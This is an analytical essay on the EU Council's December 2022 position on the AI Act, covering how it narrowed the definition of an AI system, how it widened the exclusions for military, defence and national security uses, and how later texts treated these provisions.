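# The EU Council's December 2022 position on the AI Act: the definition of AI and the exclusions from scope

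## The Council's position and the Commission text it changed

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without national laws to implement it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. On 6 December 2022 the governments of the member states, meeting in the Council of the EU, agreed on the changes they wanted. Among other changes, they revised the provisions that decide whether the Act applies to a given system. They narrowed the definition of an "AI system" so that it covered less software, and they widened the exclusions to cover military, defence and national security uses as well as scientific research.

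### What a general approach is

An EU law of this kind starts with a Commission proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, to which each national government sends a minister, must then agree on a single text. The Parliament notes in its summary of the proposal that it decides on an equal footing with the Council.

The Council and Parliament each first work out their own position on a Commission proposal. The Council's is called its general approach, and the Council takes it into negotiations with Parliament. These negotiations are called trilogues because the Commission also takes part. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), a press release of the same day, trilogues on the Act could begin only once Parliament had a position too. A general approach therefore has no legal force, but it is the text that the governments' negotiators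 defend.

Ministers had before them document 14954/22, the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022). It opens with a ten-page note summarising the changes, followed by the redrafted law. The law begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purposes, and then sets out the binding rules in articles. Recitals cannot override articles, but courts and companies use them to interpret the articles, and the Council put much of its thinking about scope in the recitals.

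### What depends on being inside the Act

The Act requires little of most systems it covers, but Article 5 bans a few practices outright. In the Council's text, these include social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character. The Council extended this ban to cover private companies as well as public authorities. Its text also bans police from using live remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places, with some exceptions.

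The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI in a listed product or area of use that must meet the Act's main requirements. The products include medical devices and lifts, and the areas include life and health insurance, which the Council added. The provider, roughly the company or public body that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment. A law firm's blog post, Inside Global Tech's *European Commission proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021), put the administrative cost of these duties at around 10 percent of a high-risk system's underlying value. The definition of AI therefore matters financially to a company whose product is in a high-risk area and whose software is borderline AI.

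Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system, for example, has to inform the people exposed to it. Most AI systems are subject to no specific duty, as recital 79 of the Council's text acknowledges. A program that recommends films would probably count as AI and still create almost no duties for its maker. But national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, could act against any AI system that presented a risk.

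None of the Act's rules, including the bans, apply to a system outside its scope, and authorities have no powers over that system under the Act. Recital 5a leaves other law in place, including data protection, consumer protection, employment and product safety law. A faulty program can breach any of these laws even if it is not AI.

Under recital 1, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. Software outside the Act's definition of AI is not subject to its duties but also seems to lack this protection against national rules, so a narrower definition does not necessarily mean less regulation. It is less clear how freely governments could regulate such software in practice, since other EU law on the single market would still constrain them.

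The Council also narrowed the law outside the definition and the exclusions. It removed three uses by police and border authorities from the high-risk list: deepfake detection, crime analytics and checks on the authenticity of travel documents. It also exempted from the high-risk category systems whose output is "purely accessory" to the decision. These changes gave companies and ministries other ways to reduce their duties under the Act, though falling outside its scope reduced them most.

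### The Commission's starting point

Article 3(1) of the Commission's proposal defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the "techniques and approaches" in Annex I. The software also had to be able to generate, for a given set of human-defined objectives, outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings.

The second condition does little to separate AI from other software. A payroll program has an objective that people gave it, and it produces outputs with effects in the world. Nearly all the work therefore fell to the list in Annex I, which had three groups:

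- machine learning approaches, by which a system learns from data how to solve a problem; the Commission named supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and deep learning among the methods;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, by which a system reasons over encoded knowledge, as in an expert system that applies a specialist's rules to a case;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as data come in), and search and optimisation methods.

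The last group made the definition very wide. Statistical methods were in use long before the term AI, and search and optimisation are routinely used to draw up timetables and plan delivery routes. Read literally, the annex covered a good deal of software that few engineers would call intelligent. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the proposal, records that stakeholders and experts were generally supportive but, like governments, wanted a revised definition.

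Article 4 allowed the Commission to update the list in the annex as technology changed, provided new entries were similar to existing ones. It would do so by delegated act, which amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law and which Parliament or the Council can block but not rewrite. But the definition depended so heavily on the annex that changing the annex would have changed the scope of the entire law, which is hard to call non-essential. The Council deleted both the annex and the power to amend it. It instead wrote the first two groups into the definition and let the Commission specify their technical elements by implementing act, which sets uniform detail for applying a law and is subject to control by member state committees.

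The Commission's proposal contained few exclusions. Article 2(3), which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reproduces beside comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". It did not mention national security, or defence as a separate category. Because of the word "exclusively", the proposal still covered systems with both military and civilian uses. It also had no exclusion for research, so no clause exempted a university laboratory that built a system for its own use.

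The Council kept the Commission's Article 2(4), which exempts public authorities of non-EU countries and international organisations when they use AI under international agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the Union or its member states. European authorities that use the results remain accountable for that use under recital 11.

Article 2(8) of the Council's text exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the obligations of users, except the transparency obligations in Article 52. The Commission's text had excluded these people from its definition of "user". The Council's version was stricter in this respect, because a hobbyist who made a deepfake would have had to disclose it.

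### Twenty months in the Council

The Council's telecommunications working party, a group of national officials, began work on the proposal in April 2021. Three successive presidencies then redrafted it in compromise texts, which are versions meant to help governments agree. The presidency rotates among the member states every six months.

Slovenia led the Council's talks first, and eighteen member states sent it written comments. Telecoms ministers who met informally on 15 October 2021 named the scope and the definitions among the points that needed more work. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), the definition of AI and police use of AI were also main subjects of the talks among justice and interior officials. This is unsurprising, since the Act does not apply to police use of programs outside the definition.

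The Slovenian draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November 2021, covered only Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, with some related changes elsewhere. It already contained much of what ministers would approve a year later. It excluded systems used solely for research and development, and it excluded national security on the ground that the EU treaties leave this to each member state. It also required an AI system to be able to work out how to reach its objectives "through learning, reasoning or modelling", to keep traditional software out.

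Slovenia's draft kept the list in Annex I but refined it. It also kept the Commission's power to amend the list and added a duty to assess every 24 months whether the list needed changing. The decision to drop the annex came later.

France redrafted the remaining articles in the first half of 2022 and presented the first complete compromise text on 17 June. The Czech presidency began with a debate on policy options on 5 July and used the results to draft a second compromise text. The working party discussed a third text on 22 and 29 September and a fourth on 25 October and 8 November. Governments also submitted written comments during this process.

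On 18 November 2022 the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU (Coreper) agreed unanimously to send the Czech presidency's final text to ministers without changes. Ministers adopted it on 6 December. A law on this legal basis needs only a qualified majority in the Council, so the presidency could have gone ahead over the objections of a few governments, but it did not have to. The Council entered the talks with Parliament without an open split over scope.

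### From the general approach to the law in force

Parliament adopted its own position, with a different definition of AI, on 14 June 2023. It kept the Commission's narrow military clause, while the Council wanted a broad exclusion for security. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

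Both lesser exclusions changed between the general approach and the Final Act. Article 2(4) of the Final Act requires the foreign authority or organisation to provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The exclusion for personal use moved to Article 2(10) and lost its exception for transparency duties, so those duties no longer apply to a hobbyist who makes a deepfake. Article numbers often differ between the two texts.

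The EU has amended the Act once since then, through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Its main effect is to delay the high-risk requirements, which will now apply to systems in the listed areas of use from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to those in listed products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The definition and the exclusions have applied since 2 February 2025. For now, they matter more for determining who is subject to the bans than who must meet the high-risk requirements,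 which do not apply yet.

The amending text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does touch Article 2, in three places:

- Paragraph 2 has new wording on products under certain sectoral laws, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. Machinery has joined that group.
- Paragraph 7, on the Act's relationship to data protection law, is also new.
- An added paragraph 13 allows the Commission to limit some high-risk requirements where a sectoral product law already gives equivalent protection.

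None of these alters the exclusions for national security, defence and the military, research, foreign authorities or personal use. The omnibus rewrites the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and adds definitions of smaller companies, but it leaves the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) as it was in 2024.

The omnibus nonetheless brings a list of AI techniques back into the law. Its new Annex XIV sorts AI systems by technology. One category covers symbolic AI, expert systems, and search and optimisation; others cover machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. The Commission may amend this list by delegated act, as it could have amended the old Annex I under its own proposal. However, the new annex has a much narrower purpose, which is to specify the types of AI system an independent certification body is competent to assess.

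## What counts as an AI system

Once the Council had deleted the annex of techniques, one sentence decided which software the Act covered: Article 3(1). Under the definition that the Council of the European Union agreed, an AI system has to meet four conditions:

- it operates, by design, "with elements of autonomy";
- it infers, from data and inputs that people or machines supply, how to achieve a given set of objectives;
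- it does this using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both;
- it produces outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, which influence the environment it interacts with.

### Autonomy, inference and outputs

The condition on outputs is much the same as in the Commission's proposal and still excludes very little. The condition on autonomy is new but also easy to meet. Earlier Czech drafts required "a certain level of autonomy". Germany objected in its September 2022 comments on the *Artificial intelligence act*, because providers could not know what level was enough until the EU's Court of Justice told them. It proposed "elements of" autonomy instead, because a system either has such elements or does not. The Czech presidency adopted this wording in its fourth compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of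 the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The new wording solved Germany's problem mainly by removing the threshold. Recital 6 explains autonomy as the degree to which a system functions without human involvement, and any program that calculates a result by itself functions this way to some degree.

The requirement that the system infer matters more. In an ordinary program, the programmer has worked out how to get from the input to the result, and the computer carries out the steps. A spam filter that follows a programmer's list of forbidden words works this way. If the programmer instead supplies thousands of labelled emails and the software finds which words predict spam, the system is inferring how to reach the result. The Commission's proposal did not require inference.

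The Council also dropped the term "human-defined" before "objectives". The presidency's note on the fourth compromise text explains that people set a system's final objectives, while the system may set intermediate ones by itself.

### The two families of techniques

Recital 6a defines the learning in machine learning as "optimizing from data the parameters of the model", where a model is a mathematical construct that turns inputs into outputs. This definition is broad enough to cover fitting a straight line, *y = a + bx*, to a set of points, since that means choosing the values of *a* and *b* that give the smallest errors. The recital's examples include neural networks, logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

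Under Recital 6b, logic- and knowledge-based systems typically have a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds facts and relationships, which human experts usually encode as rules or as structured maps of concepts. The inference engine derives new information from the knowledge base by sorting, searching, matching or chaining. The recital's examples include expert systems and, again, search and optimisation methods.

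All three items in the last group of the Commission's annex reappeared as examples in the recitals. The Council's text was still somewhat narrower, because recital 6a covers statistical techniques "for learning and inference", whereas under the annex using a statistical method was enough. A program that tabulates survey averages would probably no longer count as an AI system, but one that fits a predictive model would still count.

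In the comments on the *Artificial intelligence act* that the Council compiled in November 2021, the Czech government asked for a definition of AI that excluded linear regression and logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It thought these methods less risky than complex autonomous systems. Recital 6a of the second compromise text gave only Bayesian estimation as an example of a statistical technique, but by November 2022 the Czech presidency's own final text expressly included logistic regression as well. The Czechs had not necessarily changed their minds, because a presidency drafts on behalf of all the governments.

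### Who could change the definition

Before taking over the Council presidency, the Czech government gave other governments four options in the *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (Council of the European Union, 2022). They could return to the Commission's definition; keep the French draft's reference to learning, reasoning and modelling; limit the definition to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches; or limit it to machine learning alone.

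The paper linked this to who could amend the list of techniques. One option was to keep delegated acts. Another was to move the annex into Article 3, so that only a new law could change it. A third was to drop the annex, explain the techniques in the recitals or the article, and perhaps let the Commission specify them by implementing act. The Council chose the third option, together with the definition based on two families of techniques.

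Some governments questioned whether the treaties allowed delegated acts here. Denmark and Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to advise on the limits in Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, and Denmark asked specifically whether the definition of AI could count as a non-essential element. The Netherlands was certain the annex was essential and wanted member states to have more say over changes to it.

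Under the Council's Article 4, implementing acts could specify the technical elements of the two approaches but could not add a third, so covering a technique that belonged to neither would have required a new law.

The Commission would, however, have kept considerable influence over borderline cases. If it had adopted an act specifying that a certain optimisation method was a machine learning approach, the definition would have covered every system that used the method and met the other conditions. The change also gave the governments more influence over the Commission, partly at Parliament's expense, because Parliament has no veto over an implementing act.

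### Four test cases

**A credit score based on logistic regression.** A bank has records of past borrowers and knows which of them failed to repay. It estimates a new applicant's probability of default, *p*, with the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of late payments, and each *w* is a weight. Training consists of finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. This is learning as recital 6a defines it, by a method the recital lists, so the score is AI. The recital adds that machine learning typically deals with tasks for which other approaches fail, which is hardly true of credit scoring, but "typically" does not make this a condition.

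A welfare fraud score based on hand-written rules falls outside the Act. For example, officials might assign 10 points to a recent change of address and 40 to an undeclared bank account, and have an investigator look at every claim above 45. Under Recital 6, a system that uses rules "defined solely by natural persons" to execute operations automatically is not AI.

Banks often present the results of a regression as a table of points too. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) gives an example in which a borrower with no late payments gains 8 points, one with a single late payment loses 13, and one with two or more loses 29. Someone could not tell from the two tables which was AI, because that depends on where the numbers came from. If the welfare officials had studied statistics on past fraud before choosing their points, it would be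 unclear whether people alone had defined the rules.

A medical expert system might have two rules, both written by doctors. Under the first, certain symptoms indicate an infection. Under the second, a patient with that infection and a penicillin allergy needs a particular drug. If a patient has the symptoms and the allergy, the inference engine chains the rules and recommends the drug, although nobody wrote a rule for that combination. Recital 6b counts expert systems as AI, but the exclusion in recital 6 seems to cover this one because people wrote all its rules.

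The best way to reconcile the recitals is to say that an expert system reasons over its rules, while an excluded program only executes them. The distinction is thin, since a programmer could write out all the combinations as if-then statements and get the same recommendations.

Governments also disagreed about what the definition covered. Slovenia (2022), in a paper to the other governments dated 10 October, took recital 6 to exclude old expert systems. The US government complained in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* that the definition in the September draft still covered "hand-crafted rules-based systems".

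A hospital might schedule its staff with a genetic algorithm. The software generates many random rosters, scores each one for uncovered shifts and overtime, keeps the best, combines them, makes some random changes and repeats the process over many generations. It has no training data or knowledge base, so it fits neither family's description well, but search and optimisation methods appear among the examples for both. A court that followed the examples would treat the scheduler as AI, while one that gave more weight to the descriptions might not. I expect a court would treat it as AI, though the drafting leaves real doubt.

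### Why governments wanted a narrower definition

The Council said it made the change to provide "sufficiently clear criteria" for telling AI from more classical software. Governments had complained about the Commission's definition from the start. In the comments of November 2021, Portugal called it "absurdly vague" and circular, because the annex listed approaches to artificial intelligence, which was itself defined as anything that used those approaches. Austria thought it would cover almost any modern software. Belgium pointed out that randomised controlled trials use statistical approaches, though few people would call a medical trial AI. Slovakia asked for one practical example of a true AI system that used only the techniques in the annex's last group.

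The Netherlands also feared that a broad definition, combined with broad high-risk areas, would burden small companies whose algorithms posed minimal risk. Sweden feared that a broad definition would affect police information systems that follow fixed, human-written procedures. When the Commission later consulted on how to interpret the final definition, industry representatives repeatedly doubted that logistic regression should count as AI, Poretschkin reports.

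The general approach met some of these concerns more fully than others. It gave Denmark and Sweden the exclusion of human-written rules they wanted, but only in a recital. It gave very little to Estonia, which wanted the Act to cover only the more complicated kinds of machine learning. It responded most fully to the argument for limiting the Commission's discretion, by removing the power to extend the list.

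### Objections to the Council's approach

From the first Slovenian draft onwards, civil society groups opposed narrowing the definition of AI. The digital rights organisations AlgorithmWatch and Access Now argued in *EU policy makers*, a joint statement of November 2021, that a system's impact on people should count, whatever technology it uses. They wrote that public authorities already used simple systems to manage welfare payments and unemployment training, and that companies used them to rate people's creditworthiness. Leaving out rule-based software, they argued, would create loopholes and give organisations a reason to avoid more advanced methods.

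A defender of the Council can reply that other laws still protect people from simple software, and that AI has features which justify extra rules. Slovenia's paper, drawing on the Commission's impact assessment, lists these features as opacity, complexity, autonomy and the ability to change with new data. A hand-written points score is less opaque because an auditor can read it line by line.

That reply is only partly convincing, because a claimant benefits from a readable score only if the authority discloses it, and the Act's duties on documentation and risk management would have been useful here too. The argument about cost is also weaker than it looks, because a broad definition puts heavy duties only on software in high-risk areas, where the effects on people are greatest. I think the objection largely succeeds for the welfare score, but it is weaker for credit scoring, since the December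 2022 text covered regression.

Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, made a related argument in the essay "Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI", published in *Wired* on 2 March 2022. According to the university's summary, Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she opposed calls to restrict AI to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning that people ordinarily consider intelligent. She warned that such restrictions could leave gaps in oversight and push companies and governments towards "the second-best system", and argued that a simple, broad definition would encourage them to build clear and maintainable AI. The Council's eventual text avoids part of this problem because it sets no threshold of complexity, but it still gives providers a reason to replace a learned model with hand-written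 rules.

Slovenia did not object to regulating fewer systems, but it thought the Council should do so in Article 2, on scope, rather than in the definition of AI in Article 3. It wanted Article 3 to follow the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, so that the EU's concept of AI would match the one used internationally. Slovenia read that definition to mean that an AI system learns, models and reasons. It proposed excluding a system only if people had hard-coded its model before release and it used no computational methods that could produce outputs nobody had programmed in advance.

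This would have handled some of the test cases better. The credit score would still be covered because its weights come from data, and the scheduler because its rosters are not programmed in advance. An old expert system could count as AI and still be exempt, which is less strained than claiming it is not AI. But Slovenia preferred to restore the annex and the delegated acts, which would have revived the dispute over the Commission's powers. Nine days after Slovenia's paper, the fourth compromise text added learning, reasoning and modelling to recital 6 as examples of what AI can do, though Slovenia had wanted them in the article itself.

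The US government, by contrast, wanted a narrower definition that covered only systems widely called AI. It suggested moving the characteristics in recital 6 into Article 3, which would have made the exclusion of human-written rules binding and probably excluded many expert systems. The US paper also offered a model definition from American rules on federal use of AI, which includes any system "designed to think or act like a human". A company would find that harder to apply than the Council's wording.

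### The definition in the Final Act

The final Act moved back towards the OECD's definition. Its Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. The article no longer mentions techniques. The two families of techniques now appear in recital 12 as examples of what makes inference possible, so a new technique would not automatically fall outside the Act. The recital also keeps the Council's exclusion of systems based on rules that people alone have defined.

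The final Act dropped the implementing power in the Council's Article 4. Instead, Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the definition. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted the final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

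The guidelines require little autonomy. A system is autonomous enough if it needs a person to enter data but then generates the output by itself. It doesn't have to keep learning after release, so a model whose weights never change can still count as AI.

Two of the four cases are now fairly clear. The welfare score remains outside the definition, while the expert system falls within it, since the guidelines give early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI. Slovenia had assumed that governments did not want to regulate systems of this kind. The Commission's list of logic- and knowledge-based approaches also matches the one in the Council's recital 6b almost word for word, so that part of the general approach remains as guidance.

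The scheduler is a less certain case. That list includes search and optimisation methods, but paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation or to speed up and approximate established optimisation methods. A genetic algorithm finds approximate solutions to an optimisation problem but does not usually speed up another method, so the scheduler probably still counts as an AI system.

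The credit score, once the clearest case, is now the most disputed. Paragraph 42 gives linear and logistic regression as examples of the established methods, and says that such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Poretschkin finds two problems with this. First, under recital 12, the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing, so a model that can infer must also go beyond it. Second, although fitting a regression involves optimisation, regression models are not generally used to improve or speed up optimisation methods.

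The paper proposes to sort learning systems by how much the data shape them:

- Level 0: people fix the whole procedure in advance.
- Level 1: people fix the formula and the data set its numbers, as in plain logistic regression.
- Level 2: the data also select among structures that people have defined, for instance which variables to include.
- Level 3: the data build the structure, as in a decision tree.
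- Level 4: the data also determine how the system represents its inputs, as in a neural network.

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, level 1 systems may be outside the Act, level 2 is unclear, and level 3 and above are inside. If setting the numbers from data counts as inference, level 1 is inside too. Poretschkin therefore looks at the whole process of building a score. A bank whose analysts choose the variables by hand might stay at level 1, while a competitor that uses software to choose them would reach level 2, even if both ended up with similar scorecards.

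Lawyers at Linklaters also criticise the guidelines, writing in a note titled *EU* that they "leave plenty of grey". They add that this may not matter much in practice, because the technology behind heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. Credit scoring is an exception, because the Act lists it as high-risk and lenders often use logistic regression for it. Whether logistic regression counts as AI will become a pressing question for lenders once the high-risk requirements apply to them in December 2027. Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, is more favourable towards the Act as a whole, calling it "rock-solid".

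## Military, defence and national security uses

Software that meets the definition of an AI system can still fall outside the Act because of how it is used. The broadest such exclusion in the general approach, Article 2(3), applies to AI systems "if and insofar" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used for activities outside the scope of EU law, "and in any event activities concerning military, defence or national security".

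### What the exclusion covers

The exclusion depends on purpose, and "insofar" means that the Act can cover one use of a program and not another. Governments and the EU's Court of Justice often disagree about where EU law ends. The phrase "in any event" means that the Act does not apply to security work, such as intelligence activity, even if a court finds that the work falls within EU law.

The clause applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a company that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service is exempt, as is the service itself. It also applies "with or without modification" of the system, so an army that rebuilds a commercial product for military use does not take on the provider's duties, although other buyers can if they substantially modify a high-risk system.

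In a second paragraph, the Council excluded output produced by AI systems abroad when its purpose is military, defence or national security. The Act normally applies to providers and users outside the Union if their system's output is used inside it. For example, an American company might run its own AI on satellite images and send a member state's intelligence service a list of suspicious ships. The system never enters the EU market, but the list is used there, so the Act would apply without this exclusion.

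### Terms the text leaves undefined

Article 3 defines law enforcement as the prevention, investigation, detection and prosecution of crime, including protection against threats to public security. It does not define "military", "defence", "national security" or "public security", although Slovakia asked in 2021 for a definition of public security.

"Military" most naturally refers to the armed forces, and "defence" to the wider work of protecting a state, which also involves civilians. The treaties do not specify the difference. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a set of proposals from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) in The Hague, points out that the treaty chapters on foreign and defence policy never use the phrase "military purposes". They refer to "military or defence implications", which suggests that the two words mean different things.

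The line between national and public security matters more, because recital -12a, which explains the exclusion, keeps public security and law enforcement within the Act. The Court of Justice has described national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests from activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. EU law describes public security in much the same way. According to *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, the Court distinguishes the two mainly by how serious and specific the threat is. A threat to national security is grave and either present or foreseeable, while public security also covers the general, permanent risk of disturbances and serious crime.

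A judge can apply that test to a particular event, but a company will find this much harder when it puts a product on sale, because it does not know which threats its customers will face. Police forces and intelligence services also both work on terrorism, often together.

### Five cases

If a company trains software to find armoured vehicles in drone footage and rank them as targets, and sells it only to an army, the Act does not apply to the sale or the use. This is true even if the company is private and built the system before any army ordered it. ECNL had considered cases where the system was built before an order unclear under the Slovenian draft.

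Whether the Act applies is less clear when soldiers use an AI system on an aid mission. ECNL asked whether an army that used face and emotion recognition in a peacekeeping or humanitarian operation would be acting for a military purpose. Recital -12a gives "humanitarian purposes" as an example of a use that brings a military system back under the Act. But a mission by soldiers also looks like an activity "concerning" the military, and the text has no rule on which consideration prevails.

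If the army lends its targeting software to the police for a week to search for a suspect, the Act applies to the police's use, because the recital covers temporary as well as permanent changes of purpose. The police, rather than the manufacturer, have to make sure the system complies. This could be close to impossible if the use is high-risk, because the police would need information about the training data from a manufacturer that had no duty under the Act to record it, and the army might have classified any records that did exist.

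If an intelligence service uses a face-recognition system made for the police, the system itself has to meet the Act's requirements because the manufacturer sold it for law enforcement. The service's own use is exempt, including from the duties on users to ensure human oversight and keep logs. The service could also switch off the logging, because the exclusion applies even when a system is modified. If the service later gave its matches to prosecutors, the word "insofar" in the exclusion suggests that the Act would cover that part of the use, but the recital has no rule for it.

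A company might sell the same video-analysis product to railway operators, police forces and an intelligence service. The recital requires the provider to comply with the Act whenever a product has both excluded and non-excluded purposes. The intelligence service therefore gets a product built to the Act's standards, but it has no duties under the Act when it uses the product for national security, and nobody can use the Act to check that use.

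Vogiatzoglou concludes on Verfassungsblog, from similar rules in the final Act, that companies with both security and other customers will have to develop two versions of a system, one compliant and one not. That seems too strong, because a single compliant version could serve everyone unless the security customers wanted something the Act forbids or makes expensive. She herself doubts that separate products for national security would be profitable.

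### How the Council widened the clause

In November 2021, the Council compiled comments from seventeen governments on the *Artificial intelligence act*. At least nine of them wanted to add an explicit exclusion for national security to the Commission's narrow military clause. Several also thought the word "exclusively" in that clause was unworkable. Czechia cited an air and space defence system that could also be used against a natural object on a collision course with Earth. Sweden wrote that very few systems are made only for defence or national security.

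The Czechs also had a more practical objection. They read the proposal as exempting a security agency's systems only if the agency built them in-house, so any system it bought would have to comply. They considered this unacceptable. They and Sweden recommended wording that the Council had agreed in February 2021 for the planned ePrivacy Regulation, on the privacy of electronic communications. The general approach follows that wording closely.

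Estonia was content to keep the word "exclusively" and add national security to the exclusion. Malta instead wanted the Act to cover military systems, with exemptions only after a public consultation and an assessment of the effects on human rights.

The Slovenian draft added national security but kept "exclusively". By June 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a "vast majority" of governments strongly supported an explicit exclusion. The incoming Czech presidency offered them four versions:

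- keep the exclusion for systems "developed or used exclusively" for military or national security purposes;
- keep that wording but delete "exclusively";
- exclude systems placed on the market or put into service exclusively for those purposes, without mentioning development, which was outside the Act anyway;
- use this new wording without "exclusively".

The paper warned that deleting the word could make it unclear which systems were excluded. The Council deleted it anyway and went further than any of the four options. It extended the exclusion to defence, to activities outside EU law and, in the fourth compromise text of October 2022, to the use of systems as well as their sale and supply. The Council said it made this last change to match Article 1, under which the Act also regulates use.

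### The Council's reasons

Recital -12a justifies the exclusion of national security on three grounds:

1. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.
2. National security work has a specific nature and specific operational needs.
3. National rules already apply to it.

For military and defence uses it gives two:

1. Article 4(2) TEU applies here as well.
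2. Public international law governs the defence policies of the member states and the Union, and is a more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force and other military activities.

Critics accept what Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union says about national security but dispute its implications. ECNL argued that the Act would set basic standards for products, such as accuracy and robustness, without regulating security policy, and that governments would remain free to decide how to use those products. ECNL also cited the Court of Justice, which held in 2020 that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security.

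The treaty argument is weaker still for the armed forces. The sentence in Article 4(2) about sole responsibility mentions only national security. The second compromise text, which Germany's comments on the *Artificial intelligence act* reproduce, relied on Article 4(2) for national security but not for military uses. The Council extended the argument to military uses later. The EU can also use its single-market powers in defence, as it did in 2009 for a directive on defence procurement. Article 4(2) gives the Council a good political reason to exclude security, but it doesn't show that the Council was legally required to.

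Some of the Act's duties would cause problems for an intelligence service, which could not list its systems in a public database or tell people that it was analysing their faces. Denmark wanted assurance that no one would have to hand over information if disclosure would harm national security. But secrecy is a reason to exempt agencies only from duties to disclose. Most of the Act's requirements concern other things, such as requiring makers to test their systems for errors, which is as useful to an intelligence service as to any other user.

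The Council had already given the police a narrower exemption, which kept them under the Act but spared them from registering certain high-risk systems. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University, argued in an October 2022 legal opinion for ECNL that any exemption had to be proportionate and must not undermine EU law on matters such as the internal market or data protection, which rules out a blanket exemption. This is the critics' best argument, because the Council never explains in its recital why exemptions from particular duties would not have been enough.

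The Council did not make the exclusion depend on the quality of national rules, so a country with strict judicial control of its intelligence services gets the same exemption as one with hardly any. Ten organisations raised this problem in *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (Fair Trials, 2022), a letter sent to ministers on 17 October 2022. They warned that public bodies could use intrusive AI, including for mass surveillance, without special safeguards whenever a government invoked national security.

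In their letter, the organisations proposed to exempt only AI systems outside the scope of EU law, so that each case would depend on the limits of EU law. The general approach contains such an exemption, but the words "in any event" prevent it from having that effect. People still have some protection from other sources. Verfassungsblog notes that the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member state, has no general exclusion for national security. However, a person usually has to learn about secret surveillance before challenging it.

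International law is the Council's strongest ground for excluding military uses. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, a requirement much more directly relevant to a targeting system than a conformity assessment is. Estonia had asked for a recital explaining that international law governs lethal autonomous weapons. ECNL also accepted the reasoning, but wanted the recital to name humanitarian and human rights law, and Article 2(3) to cover only "operations having military or defence implications" carried out by military capabilities.

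The difference between ECNL's wording and the Council's is clearest in non-combat uses. An army might use AI to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use when a civilian employer does it. The Council's text could exclude this system because recruitment could count as an activity "concerning" the military, even though the laws of war contain nothing about fair hiring. ECNL's wording would keep the system under the Act.

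In a December 2022 article, AlgorithmWatch accused Germany of breaking its promises to protect fundamental rights by accepting "lavish exemptions for security agencies". Germany supported the general approach but said it saw "some need for improvements" on certain aspects (Council of the European Union, *Statement by Germany*, 2022).

### The Court's rulings of 2020

The most serious legal objection comes from two Court of Justice judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to send traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. Such data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data.

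The governments argued that national security was their own responsibility, so EU privacy law did not apply. The Court rejected this argument because the laws required private companies to process data, and EU law regulated that processing. The EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications would not apply if a state intercepted communications itself, without imposing duties on the companies.

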